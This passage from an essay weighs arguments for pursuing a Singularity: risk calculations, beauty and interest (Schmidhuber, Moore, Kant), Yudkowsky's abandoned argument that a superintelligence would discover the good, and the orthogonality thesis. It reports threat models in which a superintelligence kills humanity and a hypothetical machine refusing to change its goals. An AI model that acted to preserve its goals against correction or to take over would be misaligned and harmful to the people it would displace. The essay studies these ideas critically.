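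The break-even formula treats death as the worst result, so it cannot represent this possibility. Suppose success brings 1,400 good years and domination brings 1,400 years as bad as those would be good. Going ahead then increases expected welfare only if success is more likely than domination by about 3 percentage points. Someone who shares Pearce's priorities may think suffering matters more than happiness. If it matters ten times as much, a 5 per cent chance of domination cancels out a 50 per cent chance of success.

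### How much must people be able to foresee?

Each of these calculations depends on predicting how good the future will be. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is based on applying the death rate of today's 20-year-olds to a world that Vinge thought no present model could describe. Most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents. The actual figure could be far higher or close to 40. Jones's welfare function likewise describes how people value money and safety now, and those values might change if people merged with machines.

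If superintelligence can lead only to a quick death or a very long, good life, a person who cares only about expected years can prefer it to going without it forever as long as the probability of success is above 3 per cent. In the earlier example, where someone could say only that this probability lay between 0.3 and 0.8, the rules for choosing under uncertainty gave different answers. Here they would all favour going ahead, because even a probability of 0.3 gives 420 expected years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. If misery or the loss of humanity's future is also possible, the person needs to know much more.

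Deciding when to launch requires more precise knowledge. In the ten-year example, the right choice depended on whether safety research would reduce the risk to 5 per cent or only to 15 per cent. Bostrom includes safety tests in one of his models, where a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. He notes that such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent. If someone initially thinks these two equally likely, and the system passes five tests in a row while its risk stays the same, they should still be only about 64 per cent confident that the risk is 10 per cent. A person could therefore have good reason to want a superintelligence eventually but no good way to tell whether to launch it this year.

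## The artistic argument: beauty, novelty and creation

People rarely argue for a Singularity on artistic grounds, and those who do say much less than the writers who promise knowledge or long life. Vinge mentioned art only briefly, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's cosmism, which values growth and joy throughout the universe, is mostly about other things. Anyone assessing the argument has to construct it from works on ethics, curiosity and life in utopia.

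The artistic argument has three versions. The first is that a Singularity might lead to greater art than people could make alone. The second is that the world after it might itself be beautiful, or more interesting than ours. The third is that making superhuman minds might be a creative act worth doing. A composer who hopes to hear better music could accept the first version but reject the third, because they don't see building a data centre as creative.

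### Would a superintelligence make art?

In his 2023 essay *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Kanad Chakrabarti asks whether a superintelligence that replaced humanity would make and enjoy art. He assumes that a universe of only industry and computation would not be valuable, and proposes that art would make it more valuable. If our successors made and enjoyed art, a world without people might be less bleak than it sounds.

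Chakrabarti thinks people make art partly because of abilities that helped their ancestors survive, such as an eye for colour, symmetry and novelty. Displays of skill may also have attracted mates. Images and objects helped groups pass on ideas and stay together, and making them can bring relief or a sense of connection.

Few of these motives would apply to a superintelligence. It would have no mates to attract and probably no long childhood in which to learn a culture. A single planet-sized mind might have nobody to communicate with. Several such minds could simulate one another's thinking, or show one another their source code to avoid conflict, so they would have little use for ambiguity, which is part of what people enjoy in art.

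Other motives might take their place. A superintelligence might simulate the people who created it, much as people visit museums. It might have something like a drive for pleasure and create things "just because". If it expected to meet aliens, it might make works to improve the lives of less advanced species. Chakrabarti stresses that all this is uncertain, but he suspects that machines would inherit the human taste for making things without a purpose. Evolution tends to find new uses for powerful tools, and art has already served as part of religion, a store of value and an aid to philosophy.

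That suspicion has little support. Creatures that already enjoyed art found new uses for it, but engineers could build a mind that never enjoyed it. If almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, a superintelligence could settle every question in physics and have no interest in painting. Creativity is more likely to survive, because solving problems requires trying unfamiliar solutions, but Chakrabarti himself distinguishes creativity from art. The hope for greater art in a world without people therefore depends on predicting what the machines would value as well as what they could do.

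Chakrabarti also judged the AI models of 2023 to be poor artists. He thought they were very good at finding correlations, but that their picture of the world was not real to them as an animal's is, because an animal dies if its picture is wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, but more skill would still not give a machine a reason to make something nobody had requested.

If people survive, they can simply ask for art. The machine's motives then matter less than whether people could appreciate the results.

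### Interest as saved bits

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) offers a theory of what makes anything interesting, from a joke to a law of physics. He imagines an observer who stores everything they see and hear and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Any regularity they find allows a shorter description. For example, someone who has seen many faces can remember a typical one and then record only how each new face differs from it. Similarly, Newton's law of gravity replaces a long list of observations of falling apples with a short rule.

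Among comparable things, Schmidhuber argues, an observer finds the one with the shortest description the most beautiful. But it stays interesting only while the observer is still learning to shorten the description. Let *C*₁ be the number of bits the observer needs to describe some data before learning, and *C*₂ the number they need for the same data afterwards. Then

interest = *C*₁ − *C*₂.

Suppose an observer meets three sets of data:

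| Data | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern the observer already knows | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A new pattern the observer can learn | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

A person gets bored in a dark room, where everything is predictable, and also in front of a screen of white noise, where nothing is. In traditional information theory, the noise is full of surprises. Schmidhuber rejects this notion of surprise because the observer learns nothing from the noise that would shorten its description. Similarly, he says the best song to play next is neither one you have just heard ten times nor one with a completely strange rhythm and harmony. The best choice also depends on the listener, since people who have studied the twelve-tone method tend to enjoy Schoenberg more than those who have not.

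If the theory is right, a wholly unpredictable future would interest a human observer no more than a wholly predictable one. This is a problem for anyone who finds a Singularity exciting because nobody can see past it. But people can find something interesting without having predicted it, as long as they can make sense of it later. A reader may fail to guess the murderer in a detective novel and still enjoy seeing how the clues fit together. A Singularity could be interesting in this way if people could later understand at least its outline. If they understood it no better than goldfish understand people, which was Vinge's comparison, it would interest them no more than noise.

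The same applies to superhuman art. Suppose a machine composes a piece whose structure would save a superhuman listener 900 bits but a human listener only 100. The human would be more interested in a simpler piece that saved them 600. A superintelligence might write wonderful music for people, but only by using patterns that people can learn. Human composers and less powerful AI systems can use such patterns too. No one knows how much better the superintelligence's music would be, and a small improvement would be a poor reason to accept the other consequences of a Singularity.

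Schmidhuber's evidence in 2008 was mostly everyday examples, plus some findings about visual attention. He proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy an experience most when their predictions are improving fastest. He deliberately excluded some pleasures from his theory, such as hearing a song that reminds someone of their first kiss. The theory also has trouble explaining why someone would play the same sonata every week for thirty years. Schmidhuber could say that this listener still finds the sonata beautiful but no longer interesting, though the listener might say that it still interests them.

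Something can also be interesting without being good. A doctor might learn a great deal from an epidemic, and save many bits in Schmidhuber's sense, without being glad that it happened.

### A beautiful world with nobody in it

If beauty is good in itself, the world after a Singularity could be valuable for its beauty even if people did not understand it. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended the value of unseen beauty in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was replying to Henry Sidgwick, who thought it irrational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate.

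Moore asks the reader to imagine two worlds. One contains whatever the reader most admires on earth, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, all in perfect proportion. The other is "simply one heap of filth". Nobody has lived or ever can live in either world, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world should exist, and that people would have a duty to produce it if they could do nothing better. If he is right, beauty is part of what is good, and not only a means to enjoyment.

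The example is persuasive partly because the reader pictures both worlds and so becomes an observer of them. The reader may therefore prefer the pleasanter picture rather than the beautiful world itself. Moore himself wrote later in the same book that beauty alone has little value at most and perhaps none, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. In *Ethics* (1912) he held that everything intrinsically good involves some state of consciousness.

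He valued the admiration of beauty far more, and argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Let *a* be the value of admiring something beautiful, regardless of whether it exists, and let *b* be the value of unobserved beauty. When someone admires a beautiful thing that exists and causes their admiration, the combination has a further value *c*, so the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 1 and *c* is 50. Unseen beauty is then worth 1, admiration of an imaginary landscape is worth 10, and admiration of a real one is worth 61.

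If a Singularity killed everyone and left unfeeling machines that filled the galaxy with magnificent structures, each structure would, with these numbers, be worth 1 when it might have been worth 61. Moore's comparison of two empty worlds does not help here, because the alternative to this galaxy is one with people in it. He conceded that in any real choice, some effects on conscious beings ought to come before mere beauty.

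The admirers of beauty would not have to be human. Sidgwick limited the proper ends of action to human existence, partly because nobody in his day could study scientifically how human actions affect non-human intelligences other than God. Building such intelligences would remove that reason. They would have to be conscious, though, because admiration in Moore's sense includes a feeling such as enjoyment as well as an awareness of beautiful qualities. A machine that could only measure symmetry would not count as an admirer.

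### Could the future run out of interest?

Conscious observers might still find the world after a Singularity dull. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) tried to show that they need not be bored, even if they lived forever. He has since replaced the essay with a longer series on LessWrong, but the original states the problem clearly.

Yudkowsky thinks that solving new and complex problems could stay enjoyable without limit, if the problems break down into smaller ones and feelings reward progress at each stage. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube for the first time can be a lot of fun, but solving another one afterwards is relaxing at best. More intelligent minds tire of a problem sooner because they are quicker to notice that it resembles one they have already solved. A person who has mastered the cube may find a four-dimensional version completely new, while a superhuman mind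 would see it as the same puzzle.

But a more intelligent mind can also understand problems that would baffle a simpler one, and Yudkowsky thinks these more than make up for the loss. There are 2ⁿ possible *n*-bit descriptions, so each extra bit doubles the number of problems that someone could write down. He admits he cannot prove that the number of problems a mind can understand, or the amount of fun it can have, grows as quickly with its intelligence.

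The doubling proves less than it seems to, because almost all long descriptions are noise. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few shorter strings to describe more of them. Many of the exceptions differ only in their noise, like recordings of one tune with different static. *Infinite boredom?* (Bostrom, 1997) quotes a similar doubt from Mitchell Porter. He suggests that although there are infinitely many facts about numbers, perhaps only finitely many are interesting, or perhaps the interesting ones become so hard to find that the search is no longer worth the tedium.

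Yudkowsky also worries about emotions that suit a dangerous world. In a safe one, nobody would have the chance to save a loved one's life. He suggests that people might instead help each other in elaborate games, and that they would need to adjust some of their emotions. He therefore thinks stories set after a Singularity would make less emotional sense to present-day readers than stories set in our world. People might delight in living in a future that doesn't appeal to us, and it is unclear whose taste should decide whether that future is good.

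Bostrom is less hopeful about novelty in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). In a passage quoted by steve.blog (2024), he expects "objective interestingness" to peak around the development of superintelligence. It might stay extraordinarily high for a decade or so, then fall far below its level in even the most stagnant periods of human history, because minds might by then have discovered the most important things. If he is right, anyone who wants history to be as interesting as possible has a reason to approach superintelligence slowly, since hurrying would use up the best discoveries sooner.

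The reviewer at steve.blog thinks this forecast is plainly false. Every idea combines earlier ones, so the supply of possible combinations keeps growing. A thousand ideas make almost half a million pairs. But the reviewer and Bostrom may both be right, since there could be new ideas forever with none as important as the discovery of evolution.

Bostrom's forecast also depends heavily on the word "objective". On Schmidhuber's theory, interest depends on what a particular observer already knows, so a child born long after the last great discovery could find relativity as exciting as anyone did in 1915. In his *Book review* (2024) of *Deep Utopia*, Bayesian Investor reports that Bostrom's pages on the subject convinced him that he was confused about which kind of interestingness he valued, which seems a fair reaction.

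In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that minds at our level would share Bostrom's values in such a future, and is more curious about what far more capable creatures would do there. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* similarly calls it odd that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare. Both complaints show how much the forecasts rely on present human taste, though they don't show that such a future would be dull.

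Even a world without much novelty could be very beautiful. In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) describes how Bostrom imagines life once machines do everything better than people. People might lose much of their sense of purpose, but intense experiences of "heartrending beauty" could compensate for the loss. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh such values against each other, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

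In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares aesthetic reasons to stars, which are present in the daytime but hidden by the much brighter sun. People now have pain and injustice to deal with, he says, but if they ever finished, they could reasonably give more weight to beauty. This would give art a larger place after a successful Singularity. It is a weak reason to hurry towards one, because on Bostrom's account urgent needs currently outweigh beauty.

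### Can people create what they cannot foresee?

Bostrom also points out in the interview that a thing's aesthetic significance often depends on who made it, why, and how. Someone could therefore admire the making of superhuman minds as a creative act, apart from any art those minds produced. Moore would have disagreed, since he saw no separate value in creating beauty. But many people value a poem partly because somebody wrote it, and would care less for the same words if spilt ink had formed them by chance.

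An author normally has some idea of what they are making, but the makers of a Singularity might not know even roughly what would follow. Generative art shows that this need not rule out authorship. A generative artist sets up a process, such as a computer program or a set of rules, and lets it produce the work. In a musical dice game published under Mozart's name in the 1790s, players throw dice to choose each bar of a waltz from a table. The table allows so many combinations that its composer can have heard only a tiny fraction of them, yet the waltzes are still the composer's work.

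The composer of a musical dice game could not predict which waltz the dice would produce, but knew it would be a waltz because every bar in the table fitted its place. The composer could therefore predict the result's value but not its details. The players could not alter the table, but a superintelligence might rewrite the rules its makers gave it, and the possible results range from a golden age to extinction.

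Artists who work with chance can also throw away their failures. Schmidhuber reports making hundreds of unsuccessful attempts before he found the simple geometry behind two of his drawings, one of them a face. A photographer may keep one picture in a thousand, and choosing it is a large part of the skill. A laboratory that caused a Singularity probably couldn't discard its first attempt and try again.

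How far the makers could claim the result as their own work therefore depends on how much they controlled it. If they gave the machine stable values and it reshaped the world to fit them, as Bostrom once thought likely, they would resemble the composer of the dice game, having determined the character of the later world but not its details. If they had no idea what the machine would value, they would be more like climbers who start an avalanche with a small nudge, to adapt Vinge's comparison, and could hardly be said to have composed the result.

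This is a problem for an artist who loves the unforeseeable, because the less the makers can foresee, the more surprising a Singularity would be and the less it would be their work. They could reply that the work of art is the decision to give up control, whatever happens next. Some conceptual artists have made works of this kind, and someone might admire the decision as daring or as an achievement. But the makers could not then take credit for a good outcome while treating a bad one as outside the work.

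### Tragedy and the sublime

In *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), Friedrich Nietzsche claimed that existence is eternally justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon. He thought the ancient Greeks understood how terrible life could be, and that tragedy let them affirm it anyway. Someone might extend this to a Singularity and say that even the end of humanity would be justified if it completed a magnificent story.

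Nietzsche's claim gives little support to that conclusion. He was asking how people could affirm an existence that already contained suffering, not whether to cause more. He also wrote that people are about as aware of their place in this work of art as soldiers in a painting are of the battle around them. If so, the justification is of no use to the people themselves. A decade later, in *The Gay Science*, he wrote more modestly that art makes existence bearable.

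A Singularity also attracts people because it is frightening. Eighteenth-century philosophers called this kind of attraction the sublime. Edmund Burke argued in 1757 that danger and pain are terrible when they come too close, but can be delightful at a distance. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that volcanoes, hurricanes and stormy seas attract us more the more fearful they are, as long as we are safe.

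Someone reading about a Singularity meets this condition, but someone living through one might not, since a superintelligence that threatened everyone would leave nowhere safe to watch from. The pleasure people take in imagining a Singularity is therefore poor evidence that they would enjoy a real one. Bostrom similarly observes in *Deep Utopia* that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people who live in them.

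Kant's explanation of the sublime raises a further difficulty. He thought that a storm can crush us but also makes us aware that, as rational and moral beings, we have a worth that nature cannot take away. A superintelligence would surpass people in reasoning as well as in power. People might still feel their moral worth in front of it, but they could not take comfort, as they can with a storm, in its being mindless.

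Burke noticed that people can want to see a disaster without wanting it to happen. He believed that nobody was wicked enough to wish for London to be destroyed by fire or earthquake, even if they were safely far away. But if it did happen, he thought, crowds would come to look at the ruins, including many who had never cared to see the city in its glory. Similarly, a person can be fascinated by the thought of a Singularity and see no reason to cause one.

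### Beauty against lives

Many people think it is wrong to weigh beauty against lives at all. If a museum is on fire and a rescuer can save either a great painting or the guard, they should save the guard. Few people would change their minds if the painting were twice as beautiful.

But societies do make some exchanges of this kind. Governments pay for museums and concert halls with money that could have bought more ambulances, and most people do not think this is monstrous. The loss of life is small and uncertain, and the people put at risk can also visit the museum. Neither is true of a serious risk of extinction, which would also leave nobody to enjoy any art unless the machines were conscious.

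Even if beauty can be weighed against lives, it seldom changes whether a Singularity is worth pursuing. If success is worth 100, extinction −1,000, and going without either 0, the chance of success must exceed about 91 per cent to justify the attempt. If the beauty of the later world added 10 to the value of success, the required chance would fall only to about 90 per cent. Beauty could decide the matter for someone who was already almost persuaded, or who valued it far more than health, knowledge and long life.

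In a footnote that Bayesian Investor quotes, Bostrom imagines advanced visitors who arrive on Earth and want to preserve its human predators, including killers and death squads. The visitors think it would be a tragedy to replace this rich diversity with a monoculture of healthy people living in peace. Bostrom calls this attitude "appallingly callous". He was criticising people who want to keep nature as it is, but the charge applies equally to anyone who would risk other people's lives for a more magnificent future.

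## The argument that a superintelligence would discover what is worth wanting

The arguments from knowledge, welfare and beauty each begin with something people already value. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky proposed an argument that does not depend on any such value. He reasoned that nobody knows what is ultimately worth wanting, but a superintelligence could find out, so people should build one. He has since rejected the argument and now warns that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

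### An interim meaning of life

The first version of the argument was little more than a slogan. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list message of 18 November, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky announced an essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Yudkowsky set out this argument on 3 December 1996 in *Re: Singularity-worship*. He observed that most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch, which is unpleasant because evolution made it so. That origin doesn't justify the last goal, so Yudkowsky looked for a goal that would justify itself, much as a First Cause would need no earlier cause. He thought such a goal would hold for every mind. He couldn't work out what it was, so he adopted a provisional one, "Find the Meaning via Singularity". He expected much more intelligent minds, which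 he called Powers, to question their goals too, and concluded that they would be ethical. He thought the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if those lives had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers took people apart for their atoms.

When Yudkowsky wrote *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (7 September 1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that people would survive, because the Powers might have to use their atoms for the sake of efficiency. This did not change his plans, and he wrote that his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of the various outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent.

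That December another member of the list asked for the reasoning behind this commitment, and Yudkowsky (1998) gave an argument that assumed no goals at the start. He argued that if no goal has value, every choice is worth nothing, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision, and a person can act as if some goal has value. He did not know what that goal was, but he thought a superintelligence could find it and would do what was right.

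With its steps separated, the argument is roughly this:

1. People do not know what, if anything, is ultimately worthwhile.
2. If nothing is, no choice is better than any other, so building a superintelligence loses nothing.
3. If something is, a superintelligence is much likelier than people to discover it.
4. A superintelligence that discovered it would pursue it.
5. So building a superintelligence is a reasonable goal in the meantime.

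Yudkowsky soon turned the conclusion into a plan of action. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) described humanity's role as "to become or create our successors". *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) called for a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could start a nanotechnology war that might destroy humanity. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, a message of 9 September 1999, he hoped that the ultimate good would turn out to include endless growth for every human being. But in *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000, he refused to hope for any paradise that conflicted with the ultimate good, whatever that was.

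### The missing case

The second premise relies on a short calculation. Let *u* be the probability that something is worthwhile, and let *D* be the difference that building a superintelligence would make if so. If nothing is worthwhile, the difference is 0. The expected difference is therefore

*uD* + (1 − *u*) × 0 = *uD*.

This has the same sign as *D* whether *u* is 0.9 or 0.001. Doubt about whether life has meaning is therefore no reason to build a superintelligence or to refrain from building one.

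Whether *D* is positive is another matter. The table sets out the main possibilities.

| What is worthwhile | What the superintelligence does | Result | Does the argument count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anything | No outcome is better than another | Yes |
| Something that includes human lives | Finds it and pursues it | People live, perhaps much better than now | Yes |
| Something that gives human lives no weight | Finds it and pursues it | People may die, but the outcome is good | Yes |
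| Something that includes human lives | Pursues something else | People may die, and the outcome is terrible | No |

As with any gamble on a Singularity, *D* is positive only if success is likely enough. If the loss from failure is ten times the gain from success, the probability that the superintelligence finds what is worthwhile and pursues it must exceed about 91 per cent. Even if people can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless, they still have to account for the possibility that the machine is indifferent to what matters.

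In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), an account of his mistakes, Yudkowsky describes how he used to answer anyone who predicted that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He would say they meant either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong. He had no answer for someone who thought that wiping out humanity was wrong and that the machine would do it anyway.

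In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky called it "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would end up with arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that people had given them. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there was a point beyond which rational goals were certain to win, and thought it nearly certain that they would win in any case. If the loss would be ten times the gain, the expected gain is larger only if rational goals have more than a 91 per cent chance of winning, so the argument depends on how accurate his estimate was.

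### Does anyone know what matters?

Premise 1 is true if it means that nobody has a complete theory of value. But people do know something about what is good and bad. Most are more confident that it is bad for a child to burn to death than they could be of any step in this argument. Yudkowsky himself considered pleasure the most plausible candidate for something objectively valuable. Someone who knows even this much can say that certain outcomes would be terrible, and has a reason to avoid a machine that might produce them.

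Premise 2 depends on moral realism, the view that moral questions have answers which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Yudkowsky assumed a strong version, in which the answers are the same for every mind and probably as strange as quantum physics. He called this assumption, together with the admission that nobody knows the answers, "Externalism". The name is confusing because many philosophers use it for the view that someone can recognise a duty and feel no motivation to fulfil it. Yudkowsky's argument has to rule out that possibility for a superintelligence.

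If there are no such answers, people still have preferences. A mother wants her son to live whether or not it is an objective fact that he should. Premise 2 implies that nothing is at stake in a world without objective value, but everyone in that world could still lose everything they care about. Yudkowsky defended his assumption by saying that if it was false, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if it was true. But in that case, other people would be just as free to stop him.

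The third premise is plausible if moral truths resemble mathematical ones. AI has recently made rapid progress in mathematics, but computers can check many mathematical proofs, and nobody has a similar way to check answers in ethics. Yudkowsky took philosophers' failure to solve the problem in 2,500 years as evidence that it was beyond human ability, but 2,500 years is short compared with the future people may have if they survive.

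It is also unclear how the search would begin, since a machine with no goals has no reason to start reasoning. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a LessWrong post by a reader who still accepts the argument, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with no goals could reason its way to goals with value. But its programmers would have to make it look for value and give it a test for recognising it. With a wrong test, greater intelligence would only help the machine find the wrong thing sooner, and to write a correct test the programmers would already need to know a good deal about what is worth wanting.

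### Knowing the good without caring about it

Premise 4 is that a machine that discovered what is worthwhile would then pursue it. The main objection is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A mind could have enormous skill of this kind and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows minor exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

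The sand-counter might know more moral philosophy than any human. It could predict which acts people would condemn, and if there are moral facts, it might know those as well. But this knowledge would lead it to act morally only if it cared about doing right, or if knowing the facts somehow made it care. A con artist, for example, can understand his victims' feelings well and use that understanding to rob them.

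David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, no moral discovery could by itself give a machine a new final goal. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have desires strong enough to override what it learned, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. It might even have nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still steer events towards a goal.

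Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over the slightest ache on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a superintelligence that ignored the good might be failing to respond to a reason and still be just as powerful.

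The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not show that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent to what matters. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist both in theory and as physical machines. His theoretical example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward, whatever the reward is for. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but it shows that skilful planning can in principle serve any goal.

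Yudkowsky had argued in 1998 that arbitrary goals would not last. A superintelligence would redesign itself many times, and a goal without a deep justification would have to survive every redesign, because nothing would bring it back once it disappeared. Rational goals would survive because "questions of morality are questions of truth", and truths survive better than lies as a mind improves.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, gives a hypothetical counterexample. A machine that wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes considers changing itself to pursue happiness instead. It correctly predicts that it would enjoy the change and never want to go back, but also that it would make fewer cubes, so it declines. A person would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes for the same reason, even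 knowing that they would be glad of it afterwards. On this view, a more intelligent mind is better at protecting its goals from change.

The example is most convincing for a machine with one clear goal. People have many vague and conflicting goals, which they revise by thinking, and a machine with similar goals might do the same. But people revise their goals based on other things they care about. Someone who gives up meat after reading an argument usually already cared about animals, or at least about being consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that began without some "seed of care" would not develop one. If it did begin with one, its kindness would come at least as much from its makers as from its intelligence.

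### Would rational minds agree?

Followers of Immanuel Kant reject Hume's account of reason. They think that any being able to act for reasons is bound by certain moral principles, whatever it wants, and that understanding those principles can be enough to motivate a rational agent to follow them. If this is true of machines, premise 4 looks much stronger.

*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay published by Oxford University Press, accepts that a superintelligence could be a narrow machine with no rational life, but argues that people could rely on one to look after them only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals, suffer pain or value a relationship. Such a machine would have to be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. While trying to understand the universe, it might discover a God or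 a cosmic purpose and freely give up its earlier aims. If that purpose had no place for humans, even a machine designed to be friendly would reluctantly set them aside. The essay concludes that trying to build a friendly superintelligence might leave people worse off than not trying.

The last step is doubtful. If people did not try to make a superintelligence friendly, they would presumably get one with some other open-ended goal, and because of instrumental convergence it would have reasons to take the resources they need. The essay does not explain why they would be better off with that machine. Helping people also may not require understanding them from the inside, since a doctor born unable to feel pain could still learn to relieve it. But the essay is right that rational minds might agree with one another and still not value humans, a possibility Yudkowsky had accepted by 1998.

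In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), the physicist Frank Tipler argues that science and rationality contain an ethical system, so the usual distinction between facts and values is a mistake. He thinks this system would prevent AIs from destroying humanity even if they wished to. Science does seem to need some ethical rules, such as honesty about results. But scientists can follow all these rules and still kill laboratory mice. An AI could likewise report its data honestly to other AIs while treating humans as material for experiments.

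*A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, a 2025 forum post, expresses a similar hope. It claims that a machine which keeps improving itself will necessarily arrive at "Superwisdom" and will not pursue human extinction. This is much stronger than saying that a wise superintelligence is possible, because a single possible machine that improved itself and kept a goal indifferent to humans would refute it.

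### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave up the argument in stages. *The Singularitarian Principles*, as revised in April 2001, still calls it "probably true" that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but says it is unknown whether this would mean kindness and love. It also refers to Friendly AI, his new project of designing machines whose goals would be good for people.

By the time he wrote *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he considered the whole argument a mistake. He had pictured value as a substance that a meaningless world lacks. But choices depend only on differences in value, so the possibility that every outcome is worth 100 affects a decision no more than the possibility that every outcome is worth 0. Few people would call a world where every outcome is worth 100 meaningless. He had also pictured "should" as a force that moves any mind able to perceive it,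 and had assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel any mind must be what people mean by "right".

He thinks the calculation in premise 2 made him careless about the rest. Once he had a proof that he could ignore the possibility of a meaningless life, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely. He grouped morality with consciousness and the existence of the universe as problems too hard for humans, and thought the answer probably involved quantum mechanics, perhaps with tiny loops in time. The danger of a nanotechnology war seemed to excuse acting on his best guess. He now says people may use vague ideas while they look for better ones, but must not build a superintelligence on them, because a good reason to hurry doesn't make the task easier.

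*What I Think, If Not Why*, which Yudkowsky wrote after he changed his mind, describes an unfriendly AI as the default result of runaway self-improvement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the conclusion in the title. Their online supplement applies the same reasoning to other human values. A machine could calculate which facts would be useful and look for them without being curious, and it could try new things without ever feeling bored. For example, a machine that loved cheesecake might use up one galaxy testing recipes, then use all the others to make and eat the best one until the end of time. Knowing that a human would find this dull would not make it stop.

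The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), agrees that there is a significant chance of extinction, but thinks people might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Such a machine might hesitate to act alone on a supposed discovery about the ultimate good. This would make the search much safer, but only if engineers made the machine humble before the search began.

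### Trusting an answer nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's early argument depends on people not knowing what is worthwhile but being able to foresee that a superintelligence will discover it and act on the discovery. If they already knew what was worthwhile, they could pursue it without a superintelligence. But if they know nothing about the machine's motives, they are as clueless as anyone else who must choose without foresight.

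Predicting whether a superintelligence would find the ultimate good is harder than predicting who will win at chess, because nobody would know what success looked like. If the machine began to dismantle cities, believers and critics could disagree about whether it had discovered something more important than human life or had gone wrong. *The Singularitarian Principles* suggests that if the superintelligences were right, people who became intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and kill themselves. People of ordinary intelligence could not test this claim before they died.

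Yudkowsky also defended his trust in greater minds by saying that nearly everyone in the past, including his own earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because they had not yet thought of the necessary arguments. This is a good reason to keep thinking, but an equally good reason to doubt the young Yudkowsky's view that people should build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a decade he had come to doubt that view himself.

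Someone who still finds the hope attractive could suggest that people ask a superintelligence what is worth wanting and why, then decide for themselves whether to pursue it. They might not understand its reasons, just as the human scientists in Chiang's story struggle with metahuman research, and it might lie to them. But if it was honest, they would at least learn whether it thought human lives mattered before it acted on the answer.

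## The argument from successor minds

The young Yudkowsky was prepared to see humanity die if a superintelligence found that the ultimate good required it. Other writers would accept human extinction even without such a finding, because they think the minds that replaced us would be worth more than we are. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, wrote that he would find the extinction of humanity less tragic than a future without such minds, and added that this "sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms". In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, a critic was struck more by futurists' wholehearted advocacy of humanity's end than by their prediction of it.

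A successor is a non-human or no longer human mind that takes over humanity's leading role. People who welcome successors give at least four reasons. Some expect successors to have better lives than people can. Some think that creating them is humanity's part in the evolution of the universe. Some regard them as our descendants, whom we should be glad to help. Others value their ability to keep growing beyond human limits. Writers often combine these reasons, but each is a reason to want different successors.

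| Possible successors | Better lives | Cosmic evolution | Descent | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines that inherit human culture and spread through the galaxy | No | Yes | Yes | Only if joy is unnecessary |
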